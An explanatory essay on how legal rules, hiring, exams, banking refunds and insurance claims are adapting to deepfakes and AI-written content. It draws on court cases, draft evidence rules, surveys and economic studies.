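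The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) that would raise this bar for some recordings, in two steps:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. A general remark that deepfakes exist is not enough.
2. If the party manages this, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

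The committee says the second step is stricter because anyone can now make a deepfake easily and cheaply, and jurors find deepfakes increasingly hard to detect. At that step, a witness vouching for the recording would usually not be enough, because an honest person can mistake a fake for the real thing. The party claiming fabrication would also have to give notice before trial, unless the judge excused the lack of notice.

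The second step moves the decision from the jurors to the judge and makes the proponent lose if the judge cannot decide either way. The draft covers only generative AI, so a recording cut and rejoined with ordinary editing software would stay under the old rule. The committee has asked for advice on whether to widen the draft to all AI, but the wider version would not cover simple cutting either.

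The defendant in *Amyda* would fail at the first step because his lawyer offered only examples of other people's deepfakes. The prosecution would therefore need only the woman's testimony, and the result would be the same.

The outcome could have been different if he had hired an expert whose software flagged the video. Suppose the judge, having heard the woman identify so many details, put the odds at 20 to 1 that the video was genuine. In the tests on photographs, a flag from the best AI model had a likelihood ratio of about 38 in favour of a fake. If a flag on a video were equally strong evidence, the odds would become 20 to 38, a 34 per cent chance that the video was genuine, and the judge would have to exclude it. If the expert had instead run three ordinary detectors and reported that one of them had flagged it, the ratio would be only about 4.6, the chance that the video was genuine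 would be 81 per cent, and the jury would see it.

A judge who did not ask how often the software wrongly flags genuine videos as fake could exclude a real recording of a rape. Compression makes a false flag more likely, and the video the woman received was a copy. The prosecution would need evidence beyond her recognition of the room, such as which account sent the video, or proof that the defendant had been in her bedroom and already had the tattoo at the time.

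The committee has not settled how much a challenger must show at the first step, and the hardest case is a sworn denial. Ralph may know that he was never at Agnes's gate but have no way to prove it. If his oath is enough, anyone willing to lie can force an inquiry, but if it isn't, an honest man without an alibi or an expert cannot start one. Of the 679 surveyed judges who had never met a deepfake challenge, about 42 per cent said they would want some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35 per cent would accept a good argument for suspecting the item, and only 3 per cent would insist on an expert. Many judges would therefore let a challenge go ahead on less than the draft seems to require.

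### A rule in reserve

According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee decided in 2025 not to seek public comment on the draft, but to keep it ready to bring forward quickly if problems arose. In May 2026 it still thought an amendment unnecessary for now, citing the survey and the small number of court cases.

At the committee's October 2026 meeting, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether recordings are genuine (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI*, 2026). The meeting ended without a rule on deepfakes.

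Waiting is reasonable on the evidence the committee has, but a draft in reserve would not be much use in an emergency. It would still have to go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress, which normally takes years. Among the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55 per cent wanted the rules changed, compared with five of the 15 who had faced one. Fifteen is too few to show that experience makes judges less worried.

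Canada has chosen to issue guidance on AI and digital evidence, which the Canadian Judicial Council published in 2026. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a non-binding explanation of existing law. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it, and should decide it on the rest of the evidence. In one of the council's examples, the 2025 Ontario case *R. v. Medow*, the judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more fakes and more false accusations of fakery.

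A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is genuine before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated can face sanctions for offering it without telling the court. The rule is inexpensive and applies early, when a lawyer can still ask a client for the phone that made the recording. It would not have stopped the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had no lawyer.

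### A fake that no expert can detect

Suppose Ralph is innocent, but Agnes's nephew, who has a grudge against him, fakes a gate video that no expert can tell from a real one. He puts it on the camera's memory card, where Agnes finds it and believes it. Scholars have proposed several ways for a court to handle such a video, and Ralph's chances depend heavily on which one the court uses.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, want judges to screen disputed recordings more strictly. They proposed a two-step test that resembles the committee's draft. In one version, once the opponent has shown that a jury could find the item fake, the proponent must show that its value as evidence outweighs its harm to the other side. That test is hard to apply to the nephew's video, because the video is very valuable if genuine and very harmful if fake,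 and nobody can establish which it is.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, would have the judge decide authenticity rather than the jury. In a submission to the committee, Delfino (2025) warned that witnesses and file data may not be enough to reveal AI manipulation. She told Law360 (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*) that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and that the committee had dismissed an earlier proposal of hers "out of hand". In *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, federal magistrate judge William Matthewman also considers the present rules insufficient.

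Delfino is right about jurors, but her argument applies to judges too. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) identifies an unstated premise in the federal rules, that the people who decide authenticity can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. A judge watching the nephew's video would see exactly what a juror sees. Unlike a juror, she can hold a hearing before trial, order people to hand over devices and logs, and give reasons that an appeal court can check. She can also keep a vivid fake from the jury. But if the hearing turns up no useful evidence, she has to guess.

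John LaMonaca proposed in 2020 that a party should be able to ask for a hearing at which the proponent must support a photograph or video with other sources. This works equally well against perfect and clumsy fakes because nobody has to judge the picture, but it also excludes genuine recordings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, and proponents can find independent support for 80 per cent of the genuine ones and 10 per cent of the fakes. Judges would admit 720 genuine recordings and 10 fakes, and exclude 180 genuine recordings and 90 fakes. The share of fakes among the recordings juries see would fall from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent. As with a strict vouching rule, the exclusions would often hurt people with no other witness, such as a prisoner whom guards have beaten.

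Others think courts can manage with the procedures they have. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, warned in 2020 against technological panic and pointed to authentication rules, expert evidence, cross-examination and sanctions. Cheng reaches a similar conclusion, as do Diamantis and colleagues. Bellin does too, writing in an abstract reprinted by Solum that current rules let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI.

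This view works best when there is evidence to find outside the file. Ralph's lawyer can ask Agnes who else had access to the camera, and she will name her nephew. He can ask the camera's maker whether a clip arrived that night, and learn from its log that none did. If the camera had no internet connection and the nephew keeps quiet, the jury will probably believe the video. Jurors who judge the video by how much they trust Agnes will also get it wrong, because she is honest but mistaken.

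The table takes the worst case, in which nobody can find any evidence outside the file.

| Approach | Who decides | The nephew's fake | A genuine recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | The jury | The jury sees it and may believe it | The jury sees it |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The judge, but only if the opponent passes the first step | The jury sees it, unless Ralph's denial is enough to start an inquiry | The jury sees it, unless a bare denial is enough |
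| Delfino | The judge | Depends on the judge's guess | Depends on the judge's guess |
| LaMonaca | The judge | The jury never sees it | The jury never sees it |

No approach gets both recordings right, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. In a criminal trial, convicting Ralph on a fake is worse than losing one genuine video, which is a good argument for requiring supporting evidence when a recording is the prosecution's only evidence. The argument is much weaker when an accused person or an injured prisoner offers the recording, so a single rule for both situations would be a mistake.

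Ralph would gain more from quick access to outside evidence than from most changes to the admissibility rules. He needs the camera company's log before the company deletes it, and somebody has to pay for the request. Draft Rule 901(c) requires notice before trial, which helps Agnes prepare an answer, but it gives Ralph no new right to the records he needs to pass the first step.

### What a false denial is worth

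The liar's dividend, the advantage of calling a genuine recording fake, is hard to measure because researchers rarely know who is lying. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno avoided this problem in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) by running survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They told participants about real political scandals and added invented replies from the politicians. Some replies falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, and these either played on uncertainty about what was true or urged supporters to rally against opponents.

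Both kinds of claim raised support for the politician among people of different parties, and helped more than staying silent or apologising. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video.

The video result is the best evidence that fears about the liar's dividend are overstated, but it may not last. The people in the experiments answered before convincing fake video was easy to make, and a politician's claim that a real video is fake is more plausible now. Support for a politician also differs from a verdict, because jurors hear sworn witnesses and judges can stop lawyers from making baseless claims. Somebody would need to repeat the experiment with mock jurors and current video before courts could rely on it either way.

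A false denial can also help the person making it even if it convinces no one. Suppose an expert would charge £5,000 to examine Agnes's genuine gate video, and the mare is worth £4,000. If Ralph could force that examination just by saying "deepfake", Agnes would do better to drop the video or the case. The first step of the draft rule protects her from this, but it also makes things harder for an honest opponent who cannot afford an expert.

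*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines the same problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and similar offences. Much of the court's evidence comes from phones and social media. If a recording seems to capture a commander giving an unlawful order, he might say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, they may have to delay the trial while experts look for the original file and the platform's records. Dashti calls such objections "synthetic doubt" and distinguishes them from reasonable doubt. Judges can find one video unreliable and still convict on the other evidence.

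The court's statute forbids any reversal of the burden of proof onto the accused, so its judges could not simply ask him to prove that a video is fake. Dashti proposes three stages:

1. The party offering the recording gives a basic account of where it came from.
2. The objector identifies a concrete reason to doubt this particular item.
3. The judges examine it as closely as its importance and the reason for doubt justify.

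The second stage requires less of the objector than draft Rule 901(c) does, because he needs a specific reason but not enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The difference could matter on facts like those in *Amyda*, where the defendant had no evidence of manipulation but could have pointed out that the police had neither the device nor any history of the file. Under Dashti's approach, that might be enough for a closer look at the video, though the judges could still find the woman's identification convincing.

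Dashti also recognises that a rule favouring either side can do harm. If judges demanded full forensic proof for every video, they would lose evidence from war zones, where witnesses use ordinary phones. If they ignored every objection until the objector had proved it, a defence team without experts or the original file could not challenge a fake. Requiring the objector to give reasons is a sensible middle course for a court whose judges decide the facts themselves and can adjust how closely they look. It would be harder to apply in an American jury trial, where an inquiry into every video with a gap in its history could take days.

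Judges can also make it riskier to claim without basis that a recording is fake. Audrey Mitchell notes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that American professional rules already forbid lawyers to raise an issue without a basis in law and fact. Judges could issue standing orders that require a hearing on any deepfake claim before it reaches the jury. This should deter baseless claims in civil cases but will do less in criminal ones, because the same professional rule lets defence lawyers insist that prosecutors prove every part of the charge.

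The committee thinks judges can deal with the broader claim that jurors can't believe anything they see. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence after a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

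The ruling in *Lee* is easy to defend, because the lawyer made a claim about particular videos without any support. *Peterson* is harder to defend, because Cheng's argument for leaving the rules alone depends on jurors learning that fakes are common. If judges keep that information out of the courtroom, jurors will rely on whatever they have read, and some will have read very little. A short, neutral instruction from the judge would be better than a demonstration by one side. The judge could explain that convincing fakes are easy to make and remind jurors to consider the evidence they have heard about this recording.

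## Employers, universities, banks and insurers: new checks and shared losses

American judges have debated deepfakes for years without adopting a rule on them, while ACCA, an international accountancy body based in London, changed its exams in about four months. According to PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025), students had heard by early November 2025 that most online sittings would end. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) gives March 2026 as the start of the new system. An institution without formal rules of evidence can drop a kind of proof as soon as its managers stop trusting it, but the people it judges have less protection. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom gets a hearing or even a reason.

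### What a tailored letter was worth

Employers used to learn something from a letter written for a particular job advert, because it took effort and many unsuitable applicants didn't bother. A language model removes that effort, so the employer learns less from the letter even if every sentence in it is true.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. They had records of about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications, each made up of a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job. Text that a worker had pasted from an earlier proposal did not count as tailored.

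Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than another (roughly the gap between a good one and an average one) helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26. From late March 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, hired workers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later period the score did not predict the result.

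Employers gave more weight to reputation instead. One standard deviation on the site's reputation score was worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. This is hard on newcomers, and 84 per cent of the workers who applied in the later period had never won a job on the site.

The findings above are measured, but the study's best-known result, on who gets hired, is simulated. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT, estimated each worker's ability, and then ran the model again without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for weaker workers, so the loss fell on workers, especially those who were good and expensive.

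The simulation is harsher than the 2024 market, where a good proposal still had some value. It also leaves out AI's other effects, including its effect on how well weak programmers can code. The percentages are best read as an estimate of how much written proposals had helped good workers, not as a count of people who lost jobs.

Other studies found effects in the same direction. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by 51 per cent, but they also used Freelancer.com, so this is hardly independent evidence. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from unskilled ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to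 more interviews.

### Back in the room

Many employers now want to meet applicants in person. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reports that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring. A Dallas staffing firm estimated that 30 per cent of its clients' requests were for in-person interviews, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) cites a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, a seller of hiring software, in which more than half had added an extra interview with a person.

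Surveys can make cheating seem more common than it is. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of employers in a survey by Britain's Institute of Student Employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment. But EnterpriseAM reports that only 6 per cent of 3,000 job seekers in a Gartner survey admitted to interview fraud. These figures are compatible. If 6 per cent of candidates cheat, an employer who interviews 40 of them has about a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one cheat.

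Honest candidates also lose out when recruiters guess. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90 per cent of recruiters in one study admitted turning away real candidates whom they had taken for AI. This is the share of recruiters who had ever done so, so it doesn't show how many candidates they rejected. Candidates who never hear why they failed cannot correct the mistake. One Manchester recruiter listed delays, filler phrases and unnatural language as signs of live AI help. Nervous people and people speaking a second language show all three, and jurors who judge witnesses by their manner have the same problem.

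Interviewing candidates in person confirms who they are and makes secret help harder. It is also popular, at least in principle. In a 2023 poll reported by SHRM, 70 per cent of American adults preferred interviews in person. The poll provides little information about people who can't take a day off, pay for the train or arrange childcare, and who lose out when an employer drops video interviews.

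Universities had relied on something close to an oath. From 1893 Princeton students sat exams unsupervised, signed a pledge that they had not cheated, and had a duty to report anyone who did. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the proposal to end this system, explains why both the pledge and the duty to report had weakened. A student using AI on a small device looks much like a student who isn't, so classmates have less to report. Many reports were also anonymous, because students feared shaming on social media, and the student committee that judges these cases could not follow them up. Oath-helpers had likewise stopped being useful once they did not really know the people they swore for.

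A committee approved the return to proctoring on 7 April 2026, the faculty passed it on 11 May with one vote against, and it took effect on 1 July. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports a survey of 806 students in which 50.1 per cent were in favour and 44.9 per cent opposed. Princeton changed quickly but kept its safeguards. The supervisor only watches and reports, the student committee weighs that testimony as it would anyone else's, and the accused can still appeal. Students still sign the pledge.

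Other universities have gone less far. Stanford has allowed supervision of in-person exams across the university since September 2026 but does not require it, according to *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring*. A proposal to introduce exam supervision at Middlebury College failed, AACRAO reports. Fortune (2026) describes a "massive shift" to in-person assessment at the University of Pennsylvania, including oral exams in which students defend their written work face to face.

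Britain has moved more slowly. *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 70 per cent of the institutions that answered had no plans to reduce their online exams and 3 per cent planned to end them. *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), in the same magazine, covers a study for the think tank Policy Exchange that found 78 per cent of universities used remote online exams that counted towards results. The underlying requests for information date from 2024, so some universities may have changed course since. Philip Newton of Swansea University worked on both studies, so they are not independent evidence.

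Policy Exchange argues that unsupervised exams leave honest students with lower grades, and it is right that this gives students a reason to cheat. The e-Assessment Association, which promotes digital exams, agrees that unprotected remote exams are vulnerable but opposes moving all exams back to exam halls. The difficulties of such a move are easiest to see at ACCA. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said there was one exam centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and one described a 280-mile round trip. ACCA still allows remote sittings for medical reasons or where no centre is available. Some of these students thought a cheating minority had spoiled things for everyone else.

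### The man who paid a forged bill

Even with better checks, somebody loses money when a fake gets through. In 1762, in *Price v. Neal*, English judges decided who should bear one such loss. The case concerned two bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay, much like cheques. Both appeared to be orders from a man named Sutton to John Price, and Neal had taken them in good faith. According to Quimbee's *Price v. Neal*, Price paid the first and wrote his acceptance on the second, which his bankers then paid. A man named Lee had forged both bills and was hanged for it, so Price sued Neal for the money.

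Price lost. Neal's lawyer argued that Price "should have inquired and satisfied himself" that Sutton had drawn the bill (quoted in Woodward, *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*). Lord Mansfield agreed that checking was Price's job. Price did business with Sutton and could be expected to know his handwriting, an advantage Neal didn't have.

The rule was also meant to keep bills in circulation, because people would be slower to accept them if they might have to hand the money back months later. *The Doctrine of Price v. Neal* (Aigler, 1926) describes an earlier case in which the chief justice refused to hear evidence of forgery partly "from the danger to negotiable notes". This reason applies even when no amount of care would have caught the forgery.

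A bank is now usually in Price's position. If Ralph forges Agnes's signature on a cheque and buys a saddle with it, the bank bears the loss under this rule, because it has her signature on file and the saddler has never seen it. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to do so. The older maxim in *Bank of Pittsburgh v. Neal* (1859) instead puts the loss on the innocent party "who gave the credit", meaning the one whose trust let the fraud happen, who may have had no cheap way to prevent it.

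### Repaying people who were tricked

Now suppose that a caller pretending to be from Agnes's bank persuades her to move £4,000 to a "safe" account. Nobody has forged anything, because Agnes gave the order herself. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays* that a bank's ordinary duty is to carry out such an order. Some banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but critics called the results a "lottery", according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. (APP stands for authorised push payment, the banks' term for a transfer the customer was tricked into making.)

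Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most of these victims, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who did not take enough care. The rules do not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

The receiving bank's half matters most, because that bank opened the account the fraudster used. Suppose a check costs £10 per new account and stops one £4,000 fraud for every hundred accounts, so that stopping each fraud costs £1,000. The receiving bank has a financial reason to pay for the check if it bears £2,000 of each loss, but not if it bears none.

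Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the monthly value of these frauds over Britain's main fast payment system was about 21 per cent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Prevention and administration cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Victims got back 65 per cent of everything lost, up from 54 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a figure of 88 per cent, or £316 million over 18 months, because it counts only claims that the rules cover.

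These results are encouraging but less certain than the regulator suggests. The rules reached every bank at once, so there were no banks without them to compare against. Frontier's main evidence that the rules caused the fall is that fraud dropped most at the firms where it had been highest. The incentive could explain this, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. The trade body UK Finance adds that the evaluation under-counts slow frauds. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise, so many frauds from the first year had not yet come to light.

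Economists would expect refunds to make customers careless, but the regulator has seen no sign that people are significantly less cautious. This is weak reassurance so far, because Frontier found that only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest could not have become less careful because of it.

A victim's chance of a refund still depends on her bank. Frontier's estimates of the share repaid ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, though differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. When a bank judges whether Agnes was careless, it has a financial interest in finding that she was. She can appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body, whereas a rejected job applicant has no similar route. Refunds also give dishonest customers a reason to invent a fraud, so banks must now decide which claims are genuine.

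### A voice as a password

Many banks verify customers over the phone with software that compares their voice with a stored sample. Biometric Update reported that in February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account using an AI copy of his voice. A year later the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the American Bankers Association's magazine, described the method's "diminishing reliability". In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI had "fully defeated" it, as quoted in Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics*.

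Still, banks have been slow to abandon voice verification. In *Banks Are Wrong* (February 2026), Scamicide criticized many banks for still offering it and calling it safe. Shearman's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (2026) describes it as widely deployed in finance and public services. Bankers mostly talk of adding checks for riskier requests, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Mexico's regulator went further for transactions in branches, adding facial recognition in July 2026 to the fingerprint check that banks already used, the FIDO Alliance reports.

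Loss rules help explain the delay. British and American banks normally have to refund a payment the customer did not authorise, so a payment made with a cloned voice is closer to Price's forged bill than to Agnes's "safe" account. A bank that bears the losses may sensibly keep a flawed check. If voice login saves it 50p on each of a million calls, the bank still gains as long as the resulting fraud costs it less than £500,000.

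That sum leaves out what the customer goes through. Suppose a thief empties Agnes's account using a copy of her voice, and the bank's log records a match. She says she never called. Like Seema Misra, she is disputing a computer record that the other side keeps, and to challenge it she would need the call recording, the software's score and its error rate. If the bank treats the match as proof that she authorised the payment, it can shift the loss back to her.

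### Photographs of dented cars

Insurers encouraged customers to send photographs because it was cheaper than sending an inspector. In 2024, Allianz's British arm said that cases of people using apps to alter images, videos and documents had risen by 300 per cent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. That could mean a rise from 10 cases to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. The figure includes only cases the insurer caught, so closer checking alone could raise it. Those years also came before the best image generators, so most of the fakes were probably edited photographs.

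Checking photographs by eye would work very badly at scale. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive with photographs and 200 of the photographs are fake. If claims staff did as well as the people in Tan and colleagues' tests, they would catch about 130 fakes and wrongly doubt about 3,400 honest customers. The AI models in those tests would catch about 88 of the fakes. They flagged none of 200 real photographs, but that sample is too small to show that they would flag none of 9,800.

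Insurers can ask for photographs when the policy begins, search old claims for the same dent, or send someone to look at the car, all of which work better than studying the claim photo. An inspection is worth its cost on a £6,000 claim but not on a £150 one. On small claims, an insurer will either pay some fakes and recover the cost through everyone's premiums, or refuse some honest people, few of whom will spend months arguing over £150.
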